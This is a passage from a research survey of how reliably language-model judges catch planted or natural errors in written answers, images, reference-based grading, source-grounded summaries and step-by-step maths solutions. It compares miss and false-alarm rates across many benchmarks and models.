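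The gain was much larger for factual errors with the axis prompt, which told GPT-4-Turbo to look for invented content. Its explanations mentioned a mistake in 111 of the 356 cases where the score had not dropped, compared with 21 of 260 with the plain prompt. Going by scores alone, GPT-4-Turbo missed 74% of the factual errors with the axis prompt and 54% with the plain one. If errors mentioned in the explanations also count, it missed 51% and 50%. So it found about as many errors with either prompt, but with the axis prompt it more often left the score unchanged after finding one. A developer who uses such a judge could ask it to list the errors first and have a program deduct the marks.

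### Four other judges

Doddapaneni and colleagues also ran their three best prompts on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They ran only the plain scoring prompt on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus because they found it too expensive to test further. The fifth judge, Prometheus 2, was an open model trained specifically to grade other models' answers, and it scored with a reference. All four models were current in early 2024.

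| Prompt | Judge | Writing | Facts | Instructions | Reasoning | Harmless edits unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, with explanation | GPT-4-Turbo | 57 | 54 | 57 | 25 | 71 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61 | 73 | 54 | 41 | 71 |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 74 | 84 | 75 | 47 | n/a |
| | Llama-3-70B | 77 | 87 | 74 | 65 | 75 |
| Pairwise, with axis and rules | GPT-4-Turbo | 64 | 42 | 61 | 32 | 72 |
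| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72 | 58 | 70 | 39 | 65 |
| | Llama-3-70B | 75 | 69 | 70 | 60 | 64 |
| Reference | GPT-4-Turbo | 26 | 11 | 49 | 4 | 63 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25 | 7 | 17 | 3 | 33 |
| | Llama-3-70B | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| | Prometheus 2 | 51 | 62 | 53 | 12 | 38 |

The single-answer figures for Llama here are lower than the published ones (86%, 95%, 90% and 71%). The published figures can't be right, because the same calculation gives miss rates above 100% for some individual kinds of edit. The figures here are the misses divided by the number of answers with a recorded result. By this measure, Llama is roughly level with Claude 3 Opus on everything except reasoning.

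Without a reference, GPT-4-Turbo was the best judge in nearly every column. It had also written every answer and nearly every error, so it was grading text in its own style, and the experiment can't separate that advantage from skill at judging.

Llama appears to beat the other judges when given a reference, but it was also strict with sound answers, as the first section showed, and often gave faulty ones nearly full marks. On factual questions, it gave nine out of ten to 256 of the 458 faulty answers with a recorded score. If a catch required a score of eight or less, Llama would miss 57% of the factual errors, Gemini 42% and GPT-4-Turbo 33%, reversing the order of the three judges. For reasoning, all three miss rates were between 3% and 5%, and the stricter rule raises them to 31% for Llama, 21% for Gemini and 11% for GPT-4-Turbo. For writing and instructions, Llama still does better than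 GPT-4-Turbo under the stricter rule. Because the ranking depends so much on which scores count as a catch, it is of little help in choosing a judge.

Prometheus 2 did worse than the general-purpose models, although it was built for grading. It gave full marks to 62% of the answers with factual errors and only 38% of the harmless edits, so full marks from it were, if anything, evidence of an error. Two details soften the result. Prometheus 2 scored out of five and the others out of ten, which makes full marks easier for it to give. Its results in the table also come from rubrics specific to each task. With one generic rubric, it missed 41% for writing, 46% for facts, 46% for instructions and 18% for reasoning. The first three are better than its results with the specific rubrics, and it is slightly ahead of GPT-4-Turbo on instructions but still far behind on facts.

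### The same test on pictures

A group that includes two of the four FBI researchers has since repeated the design with newer judges and a different kind of material. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Their benchmark, FOCUS, has 4,089 edited items. Of these, 992 are harmless edits and 3,097 contain one of 39 kinds of error. (The paper counts 40 kinds by including the harmless one.)

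In one half of FOCUS, the judge grades a written answer about an image. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the original answers to 600 questions and then planted the errors. One question asks which fruit lies loose on a table, and the edit changes the strawberries in the answer to raspberries. In the other half, the judge grades an image that a model made from a written prompt. To plant these errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an editing instruction and Google's image model, Gemini 3 Pro Image, carried it out. The edits include a sign that reads "COEFEE", shadows that point towards the light, and lifelike people in a flat cartoon. Human annotators checked the items, as in FBI, and threw out errors that were too obvious.

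The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba. The table shows the range across the four, in per cent, using FBI's definitions of a miss.

| Prompt | Written answers: errors missed | Written answers: harmless edits unaffected | Images: errors missed | Images: harmless edits unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, plain | 32–44 | 43–50 | 46–55 | 55–68 |
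| Single answer, rubric | 37–48 | 42–48 | 46–56 | 57–67 |
| Single answer, axes | 25–33 | 26–43 | 33–47 | 43–60 |
| Pairwise, plain | 13–23 | 13–18 | 32–36 | 20–35 |
| Pairwise, axes | 12–16 | 12–22 | 18–26 | 11–19 |
| Reference | 15–22 | 17–26 | 22–30 | 30–36 |

These miss rates are mostly lower than those of 2024, but the judges' responses to harmless edits make it hard to call that progress. Under the plain single-answer prompt, the judges changed their scores for more than half of the errors in written answers and for at least half of the harmless edits. The gap between the two rates was 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the judge, and 9 to 14 points on images. In 2024, GPT-4-Turbo's gaps on text ranged from 14 to 46 points. The tasks differ and images may be harder, but nothing here suggests that the newer judges have become good at telling a planted error from a harmless edit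 when they score one item at a time.

Khan and colleagues find that axes improve single-answer scoring, the opposite of the result in FBI. The difference probably comes from how missed errors are counted. FBI gave the judge one axis per question. In FOCUS, the judge scores each answer on several axes, such as visual grounding and completeness, and an error counts as missed only if every relevant score stays the same. More scores mean more chances for one to move. Axes also made the scores move on more of the harmless edits, which supports this explanation. For one judge with both axes and a rubric, the scores for written answers moved on 74% of the errors and 74% of the harmless edits.

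The pairwise results are more convincing because a judge that picks winners at random will choose the original at most half the time, while scores that move at random will pass the single-answer test quite often. With axes, these judges chose the original in 84% to 88% of the written pairs, and Khan and colleagues therefore recommend pairwise comparison with axes. However, the judges also declared a winner in at least about four out of five harmless pairs. That does little harm when ranking two answers, but it makes the verdict useless as a sign that something is wrong with the loser.

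Scoring with a reference came second on misses, whereas in FBI it came first. Neither ranking means much, because the two formats define a miss differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave full marks to 15% of the faulty written answers and 17% of the harmless ones, so it marked down most answers that differed from the reference. Khan and colleagues also tried references that were not the source of the faulty answer, by having the model generate each reference again as a paraphrase or a different but correct image. For written answers, Gemini's miss rate rose from 15% to 19% and Qwen's from 22% to 23%. For images, Gemini's fell from 22% to 16% and Qwen's from 28% to 17%. Khan and colleagues conclude that image judges benefit from a varied reference. The fall could equally mean that a judge deducts marks when two pictures look different. Harmless-edit figures for the new references would settle this,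 but they report none.

The main results use each model's highest reasoning setting, but more reasoning did not reliably help. In a comparison of low, medium and high settings, more reasoning improved single-answer scoring of written answers. For images, the medium setting was best, and in pairwise comparison the high setting was generally worse than the lower ones. The researchers couldn't see the models' full reasoning, so they could only speculate about the cause.

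The judges had most trouble with images that break physical laws or common sense, such as a glass that falls and stays intact or a tool held in an impossible way. Clashing styles and half-finished scenes were the easiest to catch. Khan and colleagues advise developers to add human review for physical reasoning and fine visual detail. They also advise testing a judge on the task it will be used for, because a high rank on a general leaderboard did not predict good judging. Their own ranking calls for some caution because Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the lowest miss rates in most pairwise tests, also wrote the original answers and the errors, as GPT-4-Turbo did in FBI.

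## Giving the judge a reference answer, a source passage or a checklist

A judge that sees only a question and an answer has to know or work out whether the answer is true. If it also sees a correct answer, it only has to decide whether the two answers agree. For example, one finance question asks how much a telephone lease that began in April 2023 cost a business in the year to 31 December. The correct answer is $7,875. A judge given that figure can see that an answer of $10,500 is wrong, even if it knows nothing about lease accounting.

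Judges also tend to score answers generously when they have nothing to compare them with. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), twelve judge models rated answers to 5,000 prompts, and the scores clustered near the top of the scale because most answers look strong on their own.

How well the comparison works depends on the quality of the reference and on the judge deferring to it. In the FBI test, GPT-4-Turbo caught far more factual errors with a reference, but the reference was always the correct version of the answer it was marking, which is rarely available in practice.

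### The judge's own answer as the reference

In the maths test described in the first section, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Zheng and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a chain-of-thought prompt that told GPT-4 to solve the problem itself before grading. Failures fell to 6, but GPT-4 often copied a mistake from one of the answers into its own working. For the second, GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate call, without seeing the answers, and the judging prompt included that solution as a reference. Failures fell to 3.

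With so few trials, one or two questions could account for the difference between 6 and 3, but the drop from 14 to 3 is more convincing.

A reference answer that the judge writes itself can't help with problems the judge gets wrong. Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench includes references that GPT-4 wrote for its 40 maths and reasoning questions. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked these references in *No Free Labels* and found that 15 had either a wrong final answer or invalid reasoning behind a right one.

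### Questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues tested whether a judge can grade answers to a question it would get wrong itself. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each, and the researchers added the 40 MT-Bench questions with corrected references. Six models answered all 200 questions, so the errors were natural rather than planted. Three annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct, incorrect or unsure, and an answer with any wrong part counted as incorrect. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

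Five of the six models also acted as judges. Krumdick and colleagues measured their agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

Without a correct reference, the judges agreed well with the experts only on questions they had answered correctly themselves. GPT-4o, the strongest judge, got 68% of the finance questions right. On the ones it got wrong, its pairwise comparisons had a kappa of only 0.16 with the experts when it used its own answer as the reference. A human-written reference improved every judge in both formats, and Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, could grade better with a reference than GPT-4o could without one. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) also reports that models that had answered free-form questions wrongly could still grade other answers accurately once they had the reference.

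Krumdick and colleagues compared five conditions on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, to separate the effect of a correct reference from the effect of having any reference. The table gives the judges' kappa.

| Reference | All questions | Questions the judge itself got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a professional | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Written by GPT-4o, confirmed correct by the experts | 0.61 | 0.52 |
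| None | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Taken from another question | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Edited by a person to be wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The margins of error are between 0.06 and 0.10, so the first two rows are close. A team could probably save its experts some time by having a strong model draft the references for them to check.

In the last row, the planted error is in the reference itself. A judge that strictly followed a wrong reference would reject right and wrong answers alike, so its kappa would be about zero. The judges' kappa was 0.21, so they seem to have gone against the reference some of the time.

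### When the reference contradicts what the judge believes

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, studied this overruling by replacing correct references with false ones. They used 1,000 questions from each of three collections, NQ-Open (general questions), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (school science), plus 452 from FreshQA, which labels facts by how quickly they change.

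A random swap replaces an answer with another of the same type from elsewhere in the collection. For example, the number of University of California campuses changes from 10 to 126, and Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* changes from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. A plausible swap uses a believable mistake written by GPT-5, such as Iceland consisting of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. The researchers kept only swaps that the judges themselves judged false.

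GPT-4o then wrote two candidate answers for each question, one stating the original answer and one the swapped answer, and people checked the results. The judge saw both candidates with each reference in turn. It was told to mark the candidate against the reference, so it should accept the one that matched and reject the other.

With the original references, all thirteen judges scored between 92% and 99.7% on this task in the random-swap sets. The next table shows the results for ten of them after a random swap, in per cent. "Matching" candidates agree with the false reference, and "contradicting" candidates state the true answer.

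| Judge | NQ-Open: matching accepted | NQ-Open: contradicting rejected | SciQ: matching accepted | SciQ: contradicting rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 | 92 | 14 | 86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50 | 92 | 32 | 81 |
| GPT-5 | 99 | 93 | 99 | 92 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54 | 74 | 30 | 42 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50 | 99 | 18 | 96 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 75 | 65 | 47 | 23 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 54 | 95 | 18 | 91 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 96 | 71 | 93 | 24 |
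| Qwen-3-30B | 51 | 89 | 15 | 84 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 98 | 84 | 94 | 75 |

The two judges failed in different ways. GPT-4o usually rejected candidates that repeated the reference, although these are easy to mark, and accepted only 14% of them on science questions. Qwen-2.5-72B more often made the opposite mistake, accepting 77% of the science answers that contradicted the reference because those answers were true. Both judges have poor overall accuracy, which hides this difference.

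Plausible swaps reduced accuracy much less than random ones. GPT-4o lost 13 percentage points on NQ-Open after a plausible swap and 37 after a random one. Several results suggest that the judge's own beliefs are responsible. The loss almost disappeared when the false reference was the wrong answer that the judge itself had given. It was larger when the false reference used a famous name, for example by saying that Dwayne Johnson played the Elephant Man, than when it used an obscure one. Judges also followed false references more readily on fast-changing facts than on permanent ones.

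Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are no safer, and this holds within the Qwen-2.5 family, where the 7B model lost 42 points on SciQ and the 72B model lost 58. But GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any collection, which doesn't fit their broader claim that the weakness persists as judges get stronger. Reasoning training looks more important than size, since Qwen-3-30B lost 49 points on SciQ and its reasoning version lost 14. The evidence is thin, because only three of the thirteen judges are reasoning-trained, and the smallest of them still lost 40 points on SciQ.

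Changing the prompt helped less. Lee and colleagues tried four alternatives to their standard prompt, all on GPT-4o. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost after random swaps.

| Prompt | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37 | 49 | 27 | 33 |
| Told to rely only on the reference | 23 | 34 | 19 | 22 |
| Given worked examples with swapped references | 33 | 49 | 26 | 28 |
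| Told to reason first | 40 | 66 | 16 | 35 |
| Reasons several times, majority verdict | 43 | 65 | 17 | 40 |

The blunt instruction was the only change that helped on all four collections. Having the judge reason first made results worse on three of them, though it reduced the loss after plausible swaps on all four. The researchers read 50 cases in which GPT-4o had been right with the standard prompt and wrong after reasoning. In all 50, it had relied on its world knowledge and disregarded the reference.

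A judge that refuses to accept Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy is protecting the user from a bad reference, but Lee and colleagues argue that a judge should mark against the reference it is given, even when it conflicts with the judge's training. They have a point when the reference is newer than the training data. However, judges deferred to the reference most readily on such fast-changing facts, so the practical harm is probably smaller than the random-swap figures suggest. Overriding the reference matters more for private or invented facts, such as a company's own definition of a common term.

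A developer can easily test whether a judge uses the reference answer by replacing some correct references with wrong ones. If the judge's verdicts barely change, it is grading from memory, and its good score with correct references is weak evidence of how it would grade questions where its memory is wrong.

### Marking against the source

Many tasks have no single right answer but do have a source. A summary should agree with its article, and a chatbot that looks things up should agree with the passages it found. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) kept the judge the same and varied what it saw, using naturally occurring errors that people had already labelled.

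In one case, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the system replied that its passages didn't give an average. The judge found nothing wrong in three separate runs when it saw only that careful-sounding reply. When it also saw the passages, it pointed to the one that gives a price range per square foot.

Kumar and colleagues measured the balanced accuracy of three judges on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of labelled claims. Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of sound items that the judge does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The worst judge with the source scored far above the best judge without it, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

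A reference can't replace the source. For news summaries, a judge with a correct reference summary but no article scored 0.552, no better than a judge with neither. Giving the judge the article raised its precision (the share of complaints that point at a real error), but adding the reference to the article removed 82% of that gain. Two good summaries of the same article can include different facts, so a difference from the reference is weak evidence of an error.

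The judge needs only a small part of the source, if that part is relevant. The most relevant 11% of the text preserved 98% of the catch rate, while mixing the source with ten irrelevant documents lowered the rate by 2 to 5 points. A plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false complaints per sound answer from 12.4 to 20.9. In another experiment, numbering the source's sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88.

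Kumar and colleagues, who work for a company called Hosho, derived 83 numerical predictions from a theory of control systems and wrote them down in advance. Of the 81 they tested, 50 were right about the direction and only 32 met the standard they had set, so the measurements deserve more trust than the theory.

### False values planted in the source

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) planted errors one step earlier, in the passages that a system reads before answering. A typical question was how the basketball player Caitlin Clark's debut affected attendance in her league. The original passages reported a 48% rise, and a language model changed the figure to 35% in every passage that gave it. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered from the altered passages. All three then judged every answer against the original passages, without knowing what had changed.

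The answering model treats the false value as true and states it as fluently as it would a true one. No editor changes the answer, so the judge can't find the error by looking for a clumsy sentence. But the researchers don't control whether the error reaches the answer. About half of the 897 answers repeated it. In others, the model left it out, refused to answer or pointed out that the passages were inconsistent.

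The researchers made 300 sets of altered passages, of which 275 passed all five of their checks. One check was that no passage still gave away the original value. The rates here are based on all 300 sets, and the results for the 275 are very similar.

| Judge | Answers with the planted error that it missed | Answers without it that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.5% | 19.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 18.5% | 17.1% |
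| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.2% | 20.4% |

These judges had the passage with the true value and still missed between one in eight and one in five errors. They did worst on answers that gave both the true and the false value, missing a third of those errors. When they caught an error, at least 94% of the passages they cited were ones the rewriting had altered, so a person checking them would usually look in the right place.

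The false-alarm rate in the second column looks high probably because the judges often found real errors that weren't planted. The label records only whether the answer contains the planted value, but the judges were told to flag any conflict with the passages. Selvam and Ghosh had a reviewer look at 25 of these apparent false alarms. In 22, the judge had found a different, real error. For example, one answer credited a lease-accounting rule to the American stock-market regulator, though the passages attributed it to the body that sets accounting standards. Of the other three answers, two did contain the planted value and one was unclear.

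Most of the disputed flags were on answers in which the system refused or reported a conflict between passages. The reviewer strictly counted such an answer as wrong if the original passages supported a clear answer. A more lenient reviewer would excuse some of them, since the system was describing the altered passages accurately. There was only one reviewer, and 25 cases are too few to rule out a real false-alarm problem. The clearest check for false alarms is the 14 answers that gave the original value despite the altered passages. The judges flagged none of these in 42 verdicts.

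The design also tests whether a judge is more lenient toward its own writing, which the FBI experiment couldn't do. For each answer, Selvam and Ghosh compared the judge that had written it with the average of the other two. On answers with the planted error, the catch rate of the judge that wrote the answer was 0.5 points lower, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points lower to 1.7 points higher. So there is no sign that judges are generally lenient toward their own writing.

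Gemini caught 6 percentage points more of the errors in its own answers than the other judges did, while GPT and Grok each caught nearly 4 points fewer in theirs. Most of this is probably because Gemini was better at detecting errors in every model's answers, which raises its figure and lowers the other two. The three differences roughly cancel out in the average.

### Checklists

A checklist gives the judge yes-or-no questions instead of facts. If a user wants a four-line poem containing the word "peace", the checklist might include "Does the poem have four lines?" and "Does the poem contain the word 'peace'?" The score is usually the share of questions the judge answers with yes.

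Most of the evidence for checklists concerns agreement with people. *CheckEval* (2024) and *TICKing All the Boxes* (2024) both split a grading task into yes-or-no questions and compare the results with human judgements. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* comes closer to an error test, because it uses LLMBar's pairs. In that study, checklists helped more consistently in pairwise comparison than in single-answer scoring. None of the three plants errors of its own, so none measures how many wrong dates or missing steps a checklist would help a judge catch.

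Kumar and colleagues also tested stating the requirements an answer should meet, which is close to giving the judge a checklist. This removed 3.59 false complaints per sound answer, more than any other change in that experiment. The 32-percentage-point gain in errors caught came entirely from giving the judge the source. This suggests that a list of requirements mainly stops a judge from complaining about things nobody asked for.

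A checklist also changes what counts as a catch. With ten questions, one planted error usually flips one answer, so the score falls from 100% to 90%, and a tester who counts any drop as a catch will record a success. But answers can also flip by chance. If each has an independent 3% chance of changing from yes to no on a harmless edit, at least one will change about 26% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰). A longer list therefore catches more errors and raises more false alarms, as the extra axes did in FOCUS.

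## Errors planted in steps of reasoning, and judges trained to reason

A judge can use a reference answer to check a solution's final answer, but not the steps leading to it. Researchers use a separate task to test whether judges can check the steps. The judge reads a problem and a solution in numbered steps, and must name the first wrong step or report that every step is correct.

Suppose a baker makes 6 trays of 12 rolls, sells 50 and packs the rest in bags of two. The question is how many bags she fills. The tester plants one error in step 2 of the solution.

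| Step | Sound solution | Error carried forward | Error not carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 12 = 72 | 6 × 12 = 72 | 6 × 12 = 72 |
| 2 | 72 − 50 = 22 | 72 − 50 = 24 | 72 − 50 = 24 |
| 3 | 22 ÷ 2 = 11 | 24 ÷ 2 = 12 | 22 ÷ 2 = 11 |

A judge that solves the problem itself can reject the middle version from the last line alone, since 12 bags is wrong. The version on the right ends in the correct answer, so to catch the error the judge has to redo the subtraction or notice that the 24 in step 2 has become 22 in step 3.

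Most tests require the judge to find only the first error, because later steps are hard to label. When an error carries forward, a later step can be correct arithmetic on a wrong number, and people can reasonably disagree about whether to call that step wrong.

A judge can also flag a faulty solution but point to the wrong step, which *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) calls "inaccurate step identification". In the FBI test, GPT-4-Turbo missed reasoning errors less often than any other type. But it only had to lower a score, so the result doesn't show whether it had found the faulty step.

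### Errors that models made unaided

Three of the best-known benchmarks for this task use natural errors rather than planted ones. One is BIG-Bench Mistake, introduced in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023). It contains step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or closing brackets in the right order. People marked the first mistake in solutions to four of the kinds, with almost perfect agreement, and a program did most of the marking for the brackets. In one solution, PaLM 2 drops the word "hypochlorite" from its list in step 4 but restores it in the final answer, which is correct despite the mistake.

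For *MR-GSM8K*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected solutions to school maths problems from a small model, MetaMath-7B. The judge has to say whether each solution is correct and, if not, identify the first wrong step and explain the error. The MR-Score combines three numbers: the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, the share of faulty solutions in which it finds the first wrong step, and the share in which it also explains the error correctly. The published scores fit weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, respectively.

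*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses solutions from twelve open models to problems ranging from school to olympiad level. Up to five annotators with doctoral-level maths marked the first error in each solution, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three annotators agreed. A judge's score is F1 = 2*ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the share of faulty solutions in which it names the first wrong step and *b* is the share of sound solutions it passes. A judge that flags every solution or none therefore scores zero.

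| Benchmark | Solutions | Scoring rule | Best judge | Median judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Mistake | 2,186 | Exact step, or "no mistake" | GPT-4, 53% | 25% |
| MR-GSM8K | 2,999 | MR-Score, out of 100 | GPT-4-Turbo, 51 | 19 |
| ProcessBench | 3,400 | F1, out of 100 | o1-mini, 88 | 49 |

The rows aren't comparable with each other, and many of the weaker judges were small models. Later open models have done better. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) reports an MR-Score of 55.6 for Qwen2.5-32B, which is higher than GPT-4-Turbo's, and 4.0 for Mistral-7B.

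On MR-GSM8K, GPT-4-Turbo rejected 92% of the faulty solutions but identified the faulty step in only 49% of them. It also rejected 30% of the sound solutions. (These figures assume that "positive" in the paper's tables means a sound solution, the only reading under which they are consistent.) Adding three worked examples to the prompt reduced the share of sound solutions it rejected to 17%, but raised the share of faulty solutions it accepted from 8% to 16%.

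BIG-Bench Mistake understates the harm of false alarms because few of its solutions are free of mistakes (only 6 of 300 in the logical deduction puzzles). Tyen and colleagues compared asking the judge about the whole solution at once, about each step separately, and about each step with written reasoning. Accuracy on the mistake-free solutions fell considerably from the first method to the last. They suggest that each extra call gives the judge another chance to report a mistake. They also found that models improved their answers when told where the first mistake was, so finding the mistake was harder than correcting it.

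ProcessBench also shows how often solutions with correct final answers contain errors in their reasoning. Among these solutions, the annotators found a faulty step in 3.5% for school problems, 19% and 32% for two harder sets, and 52% for the hardest. Open models from 2024 wrote the solutions, so the shares may be lower now. Still, these results are a reason to doubt any training method that rewards a model only for its final answer.

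### Errors planted in sound solutions

Planting errors saves most of the work of finding them by hand. In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) started from PRM800K, a public collection of maths solutions in which people had labelled every step. They took solutions with no wrong steps and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain a particular kind of flaw.

The edited solutions contain eight kinds of error: needless repetition, circular reasoning, contradiction of a known fact, contradiction between steps, use of a rule that doesn't apply, a false claim stated with great confidence, omission of a necessary condition, and a subtle change to a true statement. A ninth group holds 165 sound alternative solutions as a control. The 6,216 items average 13 steps, of which about two are wrong. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the items and accepted over 92% of the edits as correct, so up to one item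 in twelve may be mislabeled.

The judge marks every step, not just the first wrong one. The benchmark's PRMScore is a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for finding faulty steps and one for accepting sound ones. The researchers chose the weights to spread the models apart. Random guessing scores 50, and people scored 83.8. The best of 25 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and OpenAI's o1-mini, both scored 68.8, although o1-mini judged only a sample of 394 items. GPT-4o scored 66.8, and the open models averaged about 57.

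The next table gives, for five of the models, the share of steps each one labelled correctly. The last three are process reward models, which give each step a score instead of writing a critique.

| Judge | Sound steps accepted | Faulty steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 89% | 50% |
| ReasonEval-34B | 79% | 48% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 96% | 21% |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 95% | 13% |

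GPT-4o caught more errors than Gemini, but it scored lower overall because of its false alarms. Sound steps outnumber faulty ones by about five to one, so by a rough calculation only about 39% of the steps GPT-4o flagged were actually wrong, compared with 46% for Gemini. The two smaller reward models approved nearly everything. This doesn't lower their scores on the control group, where a judge that approves everything gets a perfect score. MetaMath-13B scored 99.5 on the control group and 49.4 overall.

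The commercial models were best at spotting contradictions of known facts and worst at spotting missing conditions. Circular arguments were almost as hard for them to spot. GPT-4-Turbo had similar trouble with omissions in the FBI test. Needless repetition was also hard to spot, but a judge that misses it hasn't overlooked a mathematical error, because a redundant step is still true.

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) planted one error in each of 450 solutions, also from PRM800K. A language model replaced one step with a plausible version that didn't follow from the step before, for example by flipping a comparison or misapplying a rule. The replaced step was always in the middle of the solution, so a judge couldn't succeed by checking only the beginning and the end. In one experiment, the judge saw the solution up to the replaced step and decided whether that step followed. In the other,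 it saw the whole solution and had to locate the error. The researchers also ran both experiments on the untouched originals. The table shows how often each judge reported an error, in per cent.

| Judge | One step, faulty | One step, sound | Whole solution, faulty | Whole solution, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83 | 11 | 89 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95 | 30 | 88 | 49 |
| o4-mini | 92 | 10 | 94 | 40 |

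When shown whole solutions, the judges reported errors in 40% to 55% of those in which people had approved every step. A longer text gives the judge more places to raise a false alarm, as in BIG-Bench Mistake. Identifying the faulty step was even harder, with o4-mini succeeding in 68% of the faulty solutions, DeepSeek-V3.1 in 56%, and GPT-4.1 in between.

Mittal and Arike then deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to rate completeness from 0 to 4. Even with 70% deleted, the average rating stayed around 3. The reference ratings came from GPT-4.1, so they are weaker evidence than a known error position, but a 3 is generous for a solution missing most of its middle steps.

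The prompt may explain part of this weakness. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a judge found 31% of omissions in reasoning chains when the prompt asked only about factual or logical errors. Listing error types in the prompt raised this to 79% without increasing false alarms. A prompt aimed at omissions raised it to 90%, but false alarms on clean chains rose from 20% to 50%. The judge also got worse at finding contradictions and invented facts, though it found over 75% of these under every prompt. Developers therefore gain a lot by naming the likely errors in the prompt, but they have to know what those errors are.

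### When the final answer stays right

None of these tests separates an error in the steps from an error in the answer. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) separates the two in an audit of a published metric, CoT-Pass@k. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem reaches the right answer. CoT-Pass@k counts an attempt only if a model judge also approves the reasoning, to exclude lucky guesses.

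The researchers took 720 correct solutions to maths problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese and used a program to make four faulty copies of each. The judges were DeepSeek's V4-Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and R1-distill, the small model that the metric prescribes. All three reasoned at length before answering, and each judged every version three times, with the majority deciding. The table shows how often they accepted each version, in per cent.

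| Version | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number changed mid-solution, answer right | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted, answer right | 85 | 92 | 87 |
| Only the final answer changed | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer put in throughout the solution | 25 | 54 | 62 |

Changing a number in the middle of a solution had no measurable effect on any judge. Changing the final answer cut acceptance sharply for the two larger judges, which shows that they could reject a solution. But when the wrong answer also appeared throughout the reasoning, they accepted more solutions than when only the final answer was changed, though the reasoning was now worse. Repeating the wrong answer would not help a solution pass a judge that redid the mathematics, so these judges seem to check mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agree.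 Wrong answers close to the right one passed more easily. Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of those within 1% of the correct value and 26% of those more than twice the correct value.

The first edit is a less severe test than it looks. The solutions are long, typically 12,000 to 24,000 tokens (word fragments) on the competition problems, and they come from models that think aloud. The program picked a number at random, and nobody checked whether the later steps used it. A judge that ignores a slip in a side calculation may be sensible, although the prompt told it to look for calculation errors and to give the reasoning more weight than the answer. Mittal and Arike's judges caught most errors, but the solutions they judged were much shorter and each edit replaced a step that advanced the solution. The repeated wrong answer is stronger evidence because a judge has no good reason to overlook it.

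Taşaltı and colleagues describe a similar 2026 result by Sun, Yeo and others, in which frontier judges rated as flawless up to half of the solutions that had valid answers but invalid reasoning. As a result, the judge adds little to the metric. With *k* = 64, it lowered scores by an average of 19.7 points for an older generation of solvers but by only 4.1 for a current generation, whose right answers nearly always came with reasoning the judge approved.

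### Ordinary and reasoning-trained judges on the same items

A reasoning-trained model has learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to work through a long chain of thought before answering. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) repeats the BIG-Bench Mistake test with several such models. The table shows their results alongside those from the other benchmarks. The BIG-Bench Mistake figures are averages over the five puzzles.

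| Benchmark and measure | Ordinary judge | Reasoning-trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Mistake, accuracy | GPT-4: 40 | o3: 84 |
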